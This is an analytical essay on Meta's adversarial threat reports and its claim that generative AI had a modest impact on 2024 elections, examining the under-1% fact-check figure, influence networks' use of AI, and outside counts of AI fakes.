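# Meta's adversarial threat reports and its claims about generative AI in the 2024 elections

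## What Meta said about AI and the 2024 elections

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, has published reports since 2017 on the hostile networks it finds and removes from its apps. It now calls these adversarial threat reports. Meta also builds generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. On 3 December 2024, four weeks after the US presidential election, the company published its assessment of the role such software had played in a year when as many as two billion people were due to vote. Nick Clegg wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that the risks many people had warned of, such as widespread deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people) and AI-enabled disinformation campaigns, "did not materialize in a significant way" and that any impact was "modest and limited in scope".

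Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, joined Meta in 2018 and became its president of global affairs in 2022 (Data Center Dynamics, *Nick Clegg steps down as Meta's president of global affairs*). *Nick Clegg leaves Meta with Republican Joel Kaplan appointed as replacement* (Lewis, 2025) reported his departure on 2 January, a month after the statement.

Meta limited its conclusion to "what we've monitored across our services" and listed major elections in the US, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, as well as the European Parliament elections. The list does not include Romania. Axios reported in *Elections dodge deepfake threat* that authorities there were looking into whether fake accounts or lax enforcement on TikTok had helped a far-right candidate win the first round of the presidential election.

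Clegg gave several quite different reasons for the verdict. The most widely repeated figure came from fact-checking. During the election periods in the listed countries, "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". That is a percentage of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated, on any subject, but Silicon Republic's headline, *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*, presented it as a percentage of election misinformation. If politics made up only part of what fact-checkers rated, the AI share of political misinformation was higher than the published figure.

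Meta also cited its investigators, who had watched covert influence campaigns for signs of generative AI and concluded that the operators made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from it. Meta could still disrupt these campaigns, Clegg wrote, because its teams look at how accounts behave rather than what they post. The teams had removed around 20 new covert operations during the year. Most of the networks Meta has disrupted struggled to build a real audience. Russia remained the largest source, with 39 networks since 2017, compared with 31 from Iran and 11 from China. Clegg also wrote that Meta had rejected 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of the leading American candidates and President Biden in the month before election day.

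However, Clegg also wrote in the statement that a number of influence operations had shifted much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards than Meta's. Fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram, and only a few reposts reached Meta's apps. That is good news for Facebook but not necessarily for the election, since people could still see the videos on other platforms.

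### The terms behind the claims

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is Meta's policy category for covert influence operations. On its security page, Meta defines it as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy currently requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or to look authentic. An earlier wording also required that they mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The content of the posts does not matter. If a contractor in one country ran two hundred accounts under invented names and had them pose as voters in another, the network would break the rule even if every post were accurate. By contrast, a search for fake accounts would not have found the AI-generated images Donald Trump shared that falsely showed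 Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing his campaign, an example Axios gave. When Meta finds a CIB network, it removes the whole network at once. It publishes findings when it can, and warns that its reports do not cover all of its enforcement.

Third-party fact-checking is a separate system in which outside organisations, certified by one of two professional networks, judge whether posts are accurate. In September 2024 Clegg said Meta had nearly 100 such partners, working in more than 60 languages. Meta explains in *How fact-checking works* that its software picks out likely misinformation, partly from users' flags and comments expressing disbelief, and that fact-checkers also find posts themselves. They can rate a post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Under the definitions in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, deceptive AI-made images, audio and video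 normally count as Altered. Meta then adds a notice to posts with any of the first four ratings, shows most of them to fewer people, and uses software to apply the same rating to identical or nearly identical copies, a step known as matching. This system, which produced the 1% figure, has since shrunk. In April 2025 Meta confirmed that it would end the programme in the United States in favour of Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. By September 2026 it was testing Community Notes as a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries, over the objections of its own Oversight Board, as The Straits Times reported in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

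An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Llama, Meta's family of language models, is open-weight. People can use a hosted model only through its owner's servers, where the owner can log and refuse requests. Meta could count 590,000 refusals by its image generator because the generator was hosted, but it has no way to count refusals by copies of Llama on other people's computers.

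### The fears of early 2024 and the accord

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and tied the ranking to generative AI and the coming elections. That month, automated phone calls in a copy of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, people had widely shared fake recordings in which a liberal candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Many took the recordings as real before fact-checkers responded.

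In November 2023, as a British government summit on AI safety opened, The Independent reported that Clegg had compared fears about AI to the 1980s panic over video games. But he also said that industry and government needed to cooperate "right now" on AI's role in the 2024 elections.

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Meta and 19 other companies announced a pledge to cooperate called the AI Elections Accord, or in full *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The signatories made eight commitments to run through 2024, including to assess their own models for risk, try to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms, respond to it "appropriately" and tell the public what they were doing. They did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes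 generated with AI*, called the accord "largely symbolic", and Clegg told them that it was not an attempt to "impose a straitjacket on everybody".

The accord applies to content made with "open foundational models" as well as with public platforms, so on its face it covers content made with Meta's Llama. But its definition of deceptive content includes only audio, video and images, so it excludes text such as a fake news article written by Llama or another language model.

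The accord also had no auditor. The Brennan Center reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), when the accord had 27 signatories, and found that outsiders often could not verify the progress companies reported. Companies had been able to report in reply to a senator's letter, on the accord's website and in answer to the Brennan Center's questions. The Brennan Center singled out six companies for doing all three, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, but not Meta. Clegg's December 2024 statement, which cited the accord as evidence of Meta's efforts, was also the company's own account of its conduct.

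### Before the vote and after it

Seven weeks before the US election, Meta took a narrower position than it would in December. In *Testimony of Nick Clegg*, his written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 September, Clegg (2024) said Meta had not seen attempts on its apps to subvert elections with new AI tactics "that we could not address through our existing safeguards". This claim about Meta's defences allows for any amount of AI use that Meta could handle, and Clegg said people were using AI to try to interfere. His examples included synthetic profile photos on fake accounts and a Russian campaign whose fake news sites carried probably AI-written summaries of real articles. He said the defences were proving effective "thus far", but conceded that in investigations of this sort generally, "we are often acting with imperfect information".

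By December Meta had dropped the qualifier "thus far" and widened its claim from its own safeguards to the impact of AI. Clegg briefed journalists when the statement came out, and Dawn (2024) quoted him as saying, "The delta between what was expected and what appeared is quite significant." He also offered an explanation for the gap. Axios reported that Meta tries to write rules that are "agnostic about the origin of the content, whether it's synthetic or human", so operators who switched from human writers to AI gained little cover, because Meta had never identified them by their writing.

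According to The Guardian, Clegg warned at the same briefing that the low impact of generative AI was very likely to change. Dawn reported that Meta expected generative tools to become more sophisticated and more common.

In a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon, *Meta says gen AI had muted impact on global elections this year* (2024), Clegg also said that day that Meta "overdid it a bit" with content moderation during the COVID-19 pandemic and wanted to make fewer mistaken removals. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was keen to play an active part in the incoming Trump administration's debates on technology, especially AI. A company in that position would prefer to find that AI had done little harm and that existing rules were enough. This does not make the finding false, but it is a reason to ask how well the evidence supports it.

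### Three claims that the coverage ran together

The Reuters headline referred to "global elections", but the article was about Meta's apps. Dawn opened its report with fears that "did not come true as elections played out around the world", and Axios reported that elections had avoided the threat altogether. These reports treated three claims as one, although any of them could be true while the others are false: that Meta found little AI content, that AI did not help covert networks evade removal, and that AI did not affect the elections.

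The under-1% figure is direct evidence that Meta found little AI content, at least among the posts that fact-checkers rated. Showing that there was little AI content on the apps would require a random sample of what people actually saw, weighted by views, and a test for AI content with a known error rate, neither of which Clegg offered.

Investigators would have to determine whether AI helped covert networks evade removal. A count of fact-checks has almost no bearing on this, because a network can post accurate or trivial material for months. Meta's evidence has a selection problem, since it covers only the networks that Meta caught. A proper test would compare how long networks with and without AI lasted and how many real people they reached, and would add searches by outsiders for operations that Meta had missed. Clegg's argument about behaviour partly addresses this gap, since better text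 should not fool a detector that ignores text. The argument is less reassuring if AI also helps operators run the accounts, and the "incremental" productivity gains suggest that operators got some benefit from using it.

No platform alone has the evidence needed to show that AI did not affect the elections. That would take a measure of what voters saw and heard across every channel, including the phone network that carried the fake Biden call and the X and Telegram accounts that carried the Russian videos. It would also take surveys or experiments that can show whether any of it changed what people believed, whether they voted, or whom they voted for. Meta sees only the posts and accounts on its own apps, not votes. Clegg limited his claim to "our services", though the word "impact" may lead readers to infer more. The broader claim has some outside support. Reuters reported that misinformation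 experts thought AI content had so far failed to sway public opinion significantly, and the Brennan Center found "no direct evidence" that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election. But the Brennan Center also argued that outcomes are only the easiest effect to measure, and that AI was already eroding the information voters rely on.

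## How Meta's threat reports are made and what they found about AI

Meta's judgement that covert networks gained little from AI came from the investigators who find and remove those networks. Many of their investigations start with leads from Meta's own monitoring, but outsiders supply some important leads. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024) described six networks that Meta had recently removed. The French newspaper Le Monde had contacted Meta about part of one network, and the FBI had tipped Meta off about part of another.

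A tip may cover only a small part of a network, so investigators have to find the rest. They look for behavioural signals, which Meta defined in its *Adversarial Threat Report* of December 2025 as patterns of activity that do not depend on what an account posts. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in Bangladesh that kept regular shifts and posted much less on Fridays. Other networks hide behind proxy servers or buy their accounts from account farms, businesses that create fake accounts in bulk. Investigators sort these signals by the stages of an operation, from acquiring accounts and disguising them to reaching an audience and surviving takedowns. They look for the earliest stage at which Meta could have stepped in.

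Meta then works out who runs the network, a step called attribution. It usually gives only the result, such as "links to individuals in Russia", but sometimes it gives more of its evidence. In December 2025, for example, it tied a set of websites to an Iranian propaganda group partly through recycled analytics tags and an unusual combination of plugins. These led to a web designer involved in an operation Meta had disrupted years before.

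Meta then removes the accounts, watches for attempts to return and publishes a summary, which normally gives the number of accounts and Pages removed, how many accounts followed them and how much the network spent on ads. Meta also publishes threat indicators, mostly web domains and accounts on other platforms, so that other investigators can trace the operation elsewhere. Outsiders can check these indicators, but they generally cannot retrace how Meta linked the accounts on its own platforms.

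### Why Meta expected AI to make little difference

In their November *Adversarial Threat Report*, Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues (2023) explained why this method should still work against generative AI. Operators have to acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts before they can post AI-written text, and those steps leave traces. AI can add to the traces, and AI-made images had already helped researchers expose some networks.

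The cases in Meta's reports also suggest that operators were not short of content. A Chinese network of 4,789 Facebook accounts posed as Americans and copied posts by politicians of both parties from X, sometimes without deleting the "RT" that marks a repost there. This gave it a free supply of fluent American political writing, but it won no engagement from real communities before Meta removed it. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that a few operations had built large followings over the years, while many more had reached nobody. If operators mainly lack audiences, AI that writes more posts won't help them much unless it can also attract readers.

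Nimmo and colleagues called the use of AI by known operators "limited and not very effective", but it was not rare. In 2022, more than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed had profile photos probably made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older technique that can produce convincing faces of people who do not exist.

### The findings of 2024

In May 2024 Franklin and colleagues reported that they had seen no new AI tactics that would stop Meta from disrupting networks. One network they described promoted Israel's position in the war in Gaza to Americans and Canadians. It was run by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The network's accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and commented on the Facebook Pages of news organisations and US lawmakers. Meta judged that AI had probably written some of the comments.

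Meta followed a lead from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that had reported suspicious accounts on X. It found matching activity on its own apps and removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts. Meta's automated systems had been disabling many of the accounts before the investigation, but the operators kept adding replacements. The operators also seem to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a letter demanding that it stop.

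The comments do not seem to have been very good. Many had nothing to do with the posts they appeared under, and real users often called them propaganda. About 500 accounts followed STOIC's Pages and about 2,000 followed its Instagram accounts. These numbers are small, but they don't measure how many people saw the comments, because STOIC was commenting on other Pages that already had readers.

In August, Franklin and colleagues first reported "incremental" gains from generative AI, a finding Meta repeated after the election. One Russian campaign published what were probably AI summaries of news articles, gave its invented journalists consistent profile photos across the internet, and posted videos of AI newsreaders on YouTube. Franklin and Torrey (2024) reached the same conclusion in December in *Adversarial Threat Report*, with similar examples.

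"Incremental" is Meta's judgement, and the company did not publish figures for how many posts an operator produced per day with and without AI, or for what each post cost. Its finding that AI had not impeded its ability to disrupt the networks is easier to check.

### Fewer reports, more AI

According to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*, Meta's May 2025 report covered three operations, linked to China, Iran and Romania. The China-linked operation used AI-generated personas to push pro-Beijing messages in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Meta then announced that it would publish reports twice a year instead of quarterly and cover more subjects, including scams. It said this would allow deeper analysis, but readers would also wait longer to learn about some networks. The next report did not appear until December.

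Meta gave more detail about AI in its December 2025 report. Operators who once needed cartoonists, designers, writers and translators could now do much of that work with prompts, and many of the networks Meta disrupted were at least testing AI. But Meta had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in the networks' ability to evade detection. It also had not seen the savings make operations more successful, because it was still catching them early.

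One network in the same report used freelance social media managers in several African countries, probably working for people in Russia, to run Pages that posed as local news outlets. About 621,400 accounts followed those Pages, more than followed any other network in the report, and Meta's description does not mention AI. Many of the freelancers probably did not know who was behind the work. They used their own established accounts, so the operators could skip the stages at which platforms most easily catch them. This supports Meta's view that content is not the main obstacle, but it also gives some reason to doubt Meta's confidence in behavioural detection, because a real person with a real account leaves fewer suspicious traces than a fake one.

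In its *Adversarial Threat Report* of March 2026, Meta described a much broader use of AI by the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. The operators posed as journalists and activists from Pakistan's Balochistan province and promoted the central government to Pakistanis. They used AI to pick targets, to write in English and Urdu, and to create lifelike video "journalists" who appeared in interviews. About 64,000 accounts followed the network's Pages. Meta began investigating after another company shared information.

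### August 2026: every network used AI

Meta wrote in its August 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report* that every influence network it had disrupted and described in the report used some form of generative AI. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) made the slightly weaker claim that Meta finds AI in virtually every network it disrupts.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a single AI-generated profile photo is enough for a network to count. By Meta's own figure, more than two-thirds of networks already met that definition in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with its description of AI as having moved on from "an occasional tactic". Meta also does not mention AI in its descriptions of several of the 2026 networks, so readers cannot tell what those operators used it for. The changes in how the more ambitious operators used AI are more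 informative, and Meta grouped them into three trends.

Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for invented people whose photos, videos, biographies and written work all come from AI. A Russian network used them to staff a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, which had an index that supposedly measured how independent countries were. The invented analysts and former officials had matching profile photos and spoke to the camera in videos. The operators also posted fabricated papers on real academic hosting sites. Only about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

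Meta considered automation perhaps the most technically significant trend. A commercial network based in Israel, probably working for several clients, connected its software directly to an AI company's service and used it to produce comments in bulk. The network's main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists, and clusters of automated accounts commented on their posts, a setup the operators called "Mother-Child". The comments were meant to make the posts look popular so that the platform would show them to more people without paid ads. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network spent about $100 on advertising, but about 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts and about 32,500 followed its Pages.

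The comments in this network were relevant to the posts they answered, while STOIC's in 2024 often were not. More importantly, the operators were using AI to get attention, which Nimmo and colleagues had identified as the difficult part. That is a better reason for concern than more synthetic profile photos, but it does not prove that the method worked, because Meta did not say how many of the 248,000 followers were real or how many the comments had attracted.

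Meta found AI video in both state-linked and commercial operations. A Russian network aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election invented people such as "Ani, 25", who supposedly lived between Berlin and Yerevan, and made videos that matched the profile photos its operators had generated. Meta said forensic analysis could still identify AI video in most cases it reviewed, which helps investigators but is of little use to people browsing Instagram.

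Meta still stood by its assessment that behavioural detection works against AI-enabled operations. It said it had identified these networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts. But it found the Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its investigation of the Pakistani network in March had also started with information from another company. Behavioural analysis may well have uncovered the rest of both networks, but these cases do not show that Meta would have found them without that information.

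Meta was also more concerned about the future than it had been in 2024, and wrote that the defenders' advantage was real "but likely not indefinite". It expected the next phase to depend more on scale and speed than on the quality of content. It also warned that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, would be a different kind of challenge, though it had not yet seen operators use them extensively.

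### Using AI is not the same as succeeding with it

Meta's reports contain good evidence of adoption (how many operators use AI, and for what). They contain much less evidence about effectiveness, which is whether AI helps operators stay online longer, reach more real people or change what those people think. The table compares some of the networks by the uses of AI that Meta described and the followings it reported.

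| Network | Report | AI use described | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| STOIC, Israel | May 2024 | Some comments | 500 | 2,000 |
| Freelancers in Africa, probably for Russia | December 2025 | None mentioned | 621,400 | No accounts listed |
| Domestic network, India | December 2025 | Profile photos, biographies, images, captions, comments | 102,100 | 74,400 |
| Military public relations wing, Pakistan | March 2026 | Choosing targets, text, video, website | 64,000 | 5,000 |
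| "Burke Institute", Russia | August 2026 | Photos, video, biographies and other supporting material | 200 | 200 |
| Commercial network, Israel | August 2026 | Automated comments | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Meme accounts aimed at the US, Iran | August 2026 | Some content | No Pages listed | 79,400 |

Using more AI does not guarantee a larger following. But the table does not rule out that AI helps, because the networks also differed in age, budget, country and purpose.

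Follower counts are a poor measure of an influence operation's success. Franklin and Torrey described a network aimed at Russian speakers in Moldova that had around 335,000 Instagram followers, the vast majority of them outside Moldova. Meta took this as a sign that the operators had used fake engagement. An Iranian network in the March 2026 report had about 41,000 Instagram followers but, according to Meta, negligible engagement from real communities. Follower counts can also understate an operation's reach, because operators can comment on other people's Pages, as STOIC did, or buy ads. Franklin and colleagues reported that a Vietnamese firm whose campaigns mostly criticised Qatar spent about $1.2 million on Meta's ads, though only about 38,000 accounts followed its Pages.

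None of these numbers measures a change of opinion. People may follow a meme account because it is funny and ignore its politics, or believe a false post without following the account that posted it. Axios reported that the Iranian meme network had also contacted prominent political figures and news outlets to propose collaborations, and that a Meta spokesperson said none had succeeded. This is some evidence that the network failed at one specific goal, though it also comes from Meta.

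### The networks Meta did not catch

Meta sees only the networks it catches, so its record of successful takedowns also cannot rule out that AI helps operators hide. As an invented example, suppose 40 networks are active, half of which rely heavily on AI, and Meta catches 18 of the ordinary networks but only 10 of the AI ones. It could truthfully report that it had caught 28 networks by their behaviour, including 10 that used AI. But those 28 cases would not show that AI had cut a network's chance of being caught from 90% to 50%.

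Meta has also been selective about the networks it describes. In December 2025 it said its case studies of influence operations highlighted important shifts and new tactics. By March 2026 it was aiming to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts. If it succeeds, that would largely solve the problem of selective publication, but the reports would still omit networks Meta never finds.

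Meta often says it caught a network early, but it does not consistently give start dates, and some of the dates it does give suggest late detection. One Iranian operation against Azerbaijan had been active since 2022 when Meta removed it in late 2025. A second network, which Meta attributed to the Moscow news aggregator Ruposters, ran from early 2025 until the final quarter of that year, even though Meta had exposed an earlier Ruposters network in August 2024. About 238,000 accounts followed the later network's Pages, and Meta acknowledged that it had "significant organic reach" across social media. These cases show that behavioural detection can take months or years, but they do not show that AI helped either network last.

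### Doppelganger and the ads

Meta's most specific claims about its defences concern Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real news organisations. Meta exposed it in 2022 and attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency. The operators run ads through fake or hijacked accounts, sometimes to send people to the copied sites. The sites often show their propaganda only to visitors from the target country and show everyone else, including many investigators, a page of nonsense.

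By August 2024 Doppelganger appeared to be using AI to write and translate posts. It also used AI-generated images in its ads, probably so that software that looks for previously blocked pictures would not recognize them. Franklin and colleagues said these images had obvious defects. The operators made the ads even worse by writing words in forms such as "U. kr. ai. n. e" to get past text filters. Meta compared them to spammers, who use up many accounts to place a single ad before they are blocked again.

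Franklin and colleagues said Meta caught most of the ads before they ran or within hours of submission. In December, Franklin and Torrey said Meta had stopped the vast majority of attempts to target the US in October and November before any user saw them. Meta gave no count of ads or views for either claim. The ads it missed could number a handful or thousands, and an ad can reach many people in a few hours. Real users replied to some of the ads and called them Russian propaganda, so some certainly got through.

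AI Forensics, CheckFirst and Reset Tech, which investigate online platforms and influence campaigns, have challenged Meta by documenting political ads it approved from Doppelganger's operators. In April 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta that cover deceptive advertising and disinformation. Meta says in its defence that it blocks the campaign's material quickly and that few people respond to it. Franklin and colleagues quoted studies by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the security company Recorded Future, both of which found little or no real engagement with Doppelganger's material. Both sides could be right, because Meta can approve an ad, block it a few hours later and find that hardly anyone clicked on it. But low engagement does not excuse approving the ad or show how many people saw it.

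Doppelganger has also outlasted years of blocking. According to Meta, the operation's daily activity stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then resumed in March with ads aimed at Hungary before its election. The same Russian actors had meanwhile started smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the US. Meta says blocking makes the operators' work worse and reduces its reach. Outsiders would need to know how long each ad ran and how many people saw it to test that claim. In May 2024, Meta's own investigators urged technology companies to let researchers see political ads even after removing them, which would solve part of this problem.

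## What the under-1% figure counts

The under-1% figure came from fact-checkers' ratings, so it could include only posts that someone had found, chosen to check and rated. Many posts are never rated. A video about the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, though unrelated to an election, shows where this process can stop.

The video appeared on a Facebook page that posed as a news source and had 161,000 followers. It showed ruined buildings and smoke, supposedly live from Haifa in northern Israel, and a similar version had first appeared on TikTok. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Facebook video drew more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it a total of nine times. Meta's software flagged it as possible misinformation the same day and put it in the fact-checkers' queue, but they never rated it. This was not unusual, because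 Meta flags more posts than its fact-checkers can review.

The news agency AFP did check the TikTok version and found it false and AI-generated. Matching might have applied a rating to the Facebook video, but the Oversight Board thought the text overlaid on that video may have prevented a match. The Facebook video had no rating, so a count of ratings excludes it. Weeks later, the Board found several more versions on Meta's platforms, none of them labeled.

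Meta says in *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* that fact-checkers prioritise provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but the claims they check are not a representative sample of what people see. The sample could over-represent or under-represent AI content, since fact-checkers may check a shocking deepfake of a candidate first and never reach hundreds of dull AI images with a few shares each.

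Only public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads are eligible for fact-checking, which leaves out WhatsApp. Meta also pays for fact-check articles linked to specific posts on its platforms, as the Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta’s fact-checking program works* (2025) explained. A fake that spreads only on Telegram or X would therefore not count.

A fact-checker's rating does not establish whether a post is "AI content". The "Altered" rating covers AI-made pictures, but also a video slowed down to make a speaker sound drunk. An AI picture can get a "False" rating instead if the problem is the claim that comes with it. Text is harder to classify, because a fact-checker can show that an article is false without knowing whether a language model wrote it. Meta must have used some other method to pick out the AI items, such as a tag or a search of the fact-checkers' articles, and it has not said which.

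### What fact-checkers leave alone

Meta's fact-checking programme exempts politicians. PolitiFact, one of its original partners, wrote that Meta had excluded politicians' speech from the start. Poynter (2022) quoted a version of the rule that also covered photos, videos and other content clearly labelled as the work of a politician or campaign, and counted candidates as politicians. Snopes (2022) wrote that Meta sometimes let the fact-checkers decide who qualified in unclear cases, such as a part-time elected official.

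The exemption matters for AI because Meta had told political operatives that it would handle sensitive AI images through fact-checking rather than its rules on manipulated media. The Washington Examiner's *Meta won't fact-check AI-generated posts from politicians* pointed out that this exempted AI-generated content posted by Trump or Biden. Candidates, who had the most to gain from an election fake, could therefore post one without it being added to the count.

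Fact-checkers also do not rate the authenticity of AI media that already carries one of Meta's AI labels or watermarks, though they can still rate a separate false claim in the same post. This exemption is reasonable, since a label tells people that AI was used. But it means the AI share could fall because Meta labelled more content, even if people posted just as much AI media.

There is also political AI content that makes no factual claim for a fact-checker to rate. In Indonesia, one of the countries on Meta's list, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, the winning candidate and a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons to make him look lovable. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because this lowers their legal and reputational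 risk. A count of misinformation would miss much of this work, and perhaps should, but it is still part of AI's role in elections.

### Two halves of a fraction

Meta's figure is AI content on political and social subjects as a share of misinformation on every subject, including miracle cures, fake investments and celebrity hoaxes. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* and Silicon Republic both mistakenly describe it as a share of election misinformation.

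Suppose fact-checkers rate 1,000 items as misinformation, 300 of them about politics, and 9 of those 300 are AI-generated. AI political content is then 0.9% of all the misinformation, so Meta could truthfully say "less than 1%", but it is 3% of the political misinformation. AI's share of political misinformation is Meta's figure divided by the political share of all misinformation. With a Meta figure just under 1%, AI's share would be about 1.4% if politics and social topics made up 70% of the misinformation, and almost 10% if they made up 10%.

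This happens with real data too. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 1,291 fact-checks in 2024. AI featured in 108 of them (8.4%), but only 12 of those were about the national election. Those 12 are 0.9% of all its fact-checks that year and 3.9% of the 307 about the election. The most common AI fakes were investment scams, often with cloned voices of politicians and business leaders, and as many AI fakes were about fake health cures as about the election. These figures do not reproduce Meta's calculation, because Meta's numerator also includes other politics and social topics. They do show that a fact-checker could report under 1% in a year when one in twelve of its fact-checks involved AI.

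AI's share also depends on whether copies are counted. Meta wrote of "ratings" in one half of the sentence and "misinformation" in the other, and did not say whether either included the posts that matching had labelled automatically. Suppose fact-checkers rate 50 AI items with 30 copies each and 950 other items with 200 copies each. AI makes up 5% of the ratings but only about 0.8% of the copies (1,500 of 191,500). If the AI items instead have 200 copies each and the others have 30, AI makes up about 26% of the copies.

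The direction of this effect is unclear in practice. Old videos with false captions can circulate for years and collect many copies. A person with an image generator can make 50 slightly different pictures instead of reposting one, and matching may not connect them. Matching can also connect images it shouldn't. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, admitted that Meta's systems had wrongly put a fact-check label on a picture of Trump after the assassination attempt.

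Meta did not publish the numerator or denominator behind this figure, the dates of each "election period", a breakdown by country, or view counts. Most of this information would fit in a short table. "Less than 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.01%, and a very low share in one large country could hide a much higher share in another.

### What other people counted

Nobody outside Meta has published a count with the same numerator and denominator, so no outside count can confirm or refute the figure. But several outside counts can test the broader idea that only a small part of the false content in the 2024 elections was AI-generated.

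*2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) analysed 258 fact-checks that BOOM published about India's national election from March to May. Only 12 involved AI: three deepfakes and nine cloned voices. Another 111 used old or unrelated pictures and videos, and 53 used cropped, edited or otherwise manipulated material. A professor whose department had built a deepfake detector told BOOM that the team had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes. It processed about 800 to 1,000 in three months.

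Another fact-checker, Logically Facts (2024), debunked 224 claims between 1 February and 4 June and also found that simple edits, mislabelled material and old footage were the most common methods. The same methods were most common in the posts that Indian WhatsApp users sent to a helpline Meta had launched to combat AI misinformation, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

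In the United States, the News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge news, collected viral falsehoods about the presidential race. As Americans went to the polls, it reported in *Experts* that about 44% of its examples took real material out of context. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that the project had found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made without AI, as AI fakes. If the cheap fakes are the same examples as the 44%, AI fakes made up roughly 6% of the collection. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by more than 20 to one.

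Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in WIRED magazine's database of 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read aloud. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to hire an actor, an editor or a Photoshop expert instead, and the estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One supposed AI fake turned out to be a video with a hired actor.

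This is good evidence that the known fakes did not need AI, but weaker evidence about how many fakes there were, because the database doesn't show the total and includes only cases people had noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that it might have many missing entries, though a separate list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand videos would also be expensive to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the videos would still need an audience, which AI does not supply.

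Counts based on news coverage need even more care. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon found 62 separate AI-related cases in 1,536 news articles about India's election, from January to June 2024. The ratio of cases to articles, 4%, is meaningless because several articles can describe the same case and the cases include ordinary campaigning.

*BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) repeated BOOM's count the following year. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checkers covers much of Europe, also produces a monthly count. *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (EDMO, 2026) uses December 2025 totals from 38 organisations. The table counts fact-checks, not posts or views.

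| Source | Subject | Period | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jacob | India's national election | March to May 2024 | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
| BOOM | All subjects | 2024 | 1,291 | 108 | 8.4% |
| Chowdhury | All subjects | 2025 | 1,067 | 219 | 20.5% |
| EDMO | All subjects | December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |

The 2024 shares are several times higher than Meta's but still support its broad conclusion. Whether the AI share was 1% or 5%, people used older, simpler methods to make most of the false election content that fact-checkers found. However, "less than 1%" suggests that AI-made content was nearly absent, and these counts do not support that.

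### The AI content that platforms miss

All of these counts rely on people noticing that something is fake, so an independent check on how much AI content they miss would help. Meta's labels could provide one if its software reliably recognised AI images and videos. The company could then count this content directly and compare the result with the fact-checkers' ratings.

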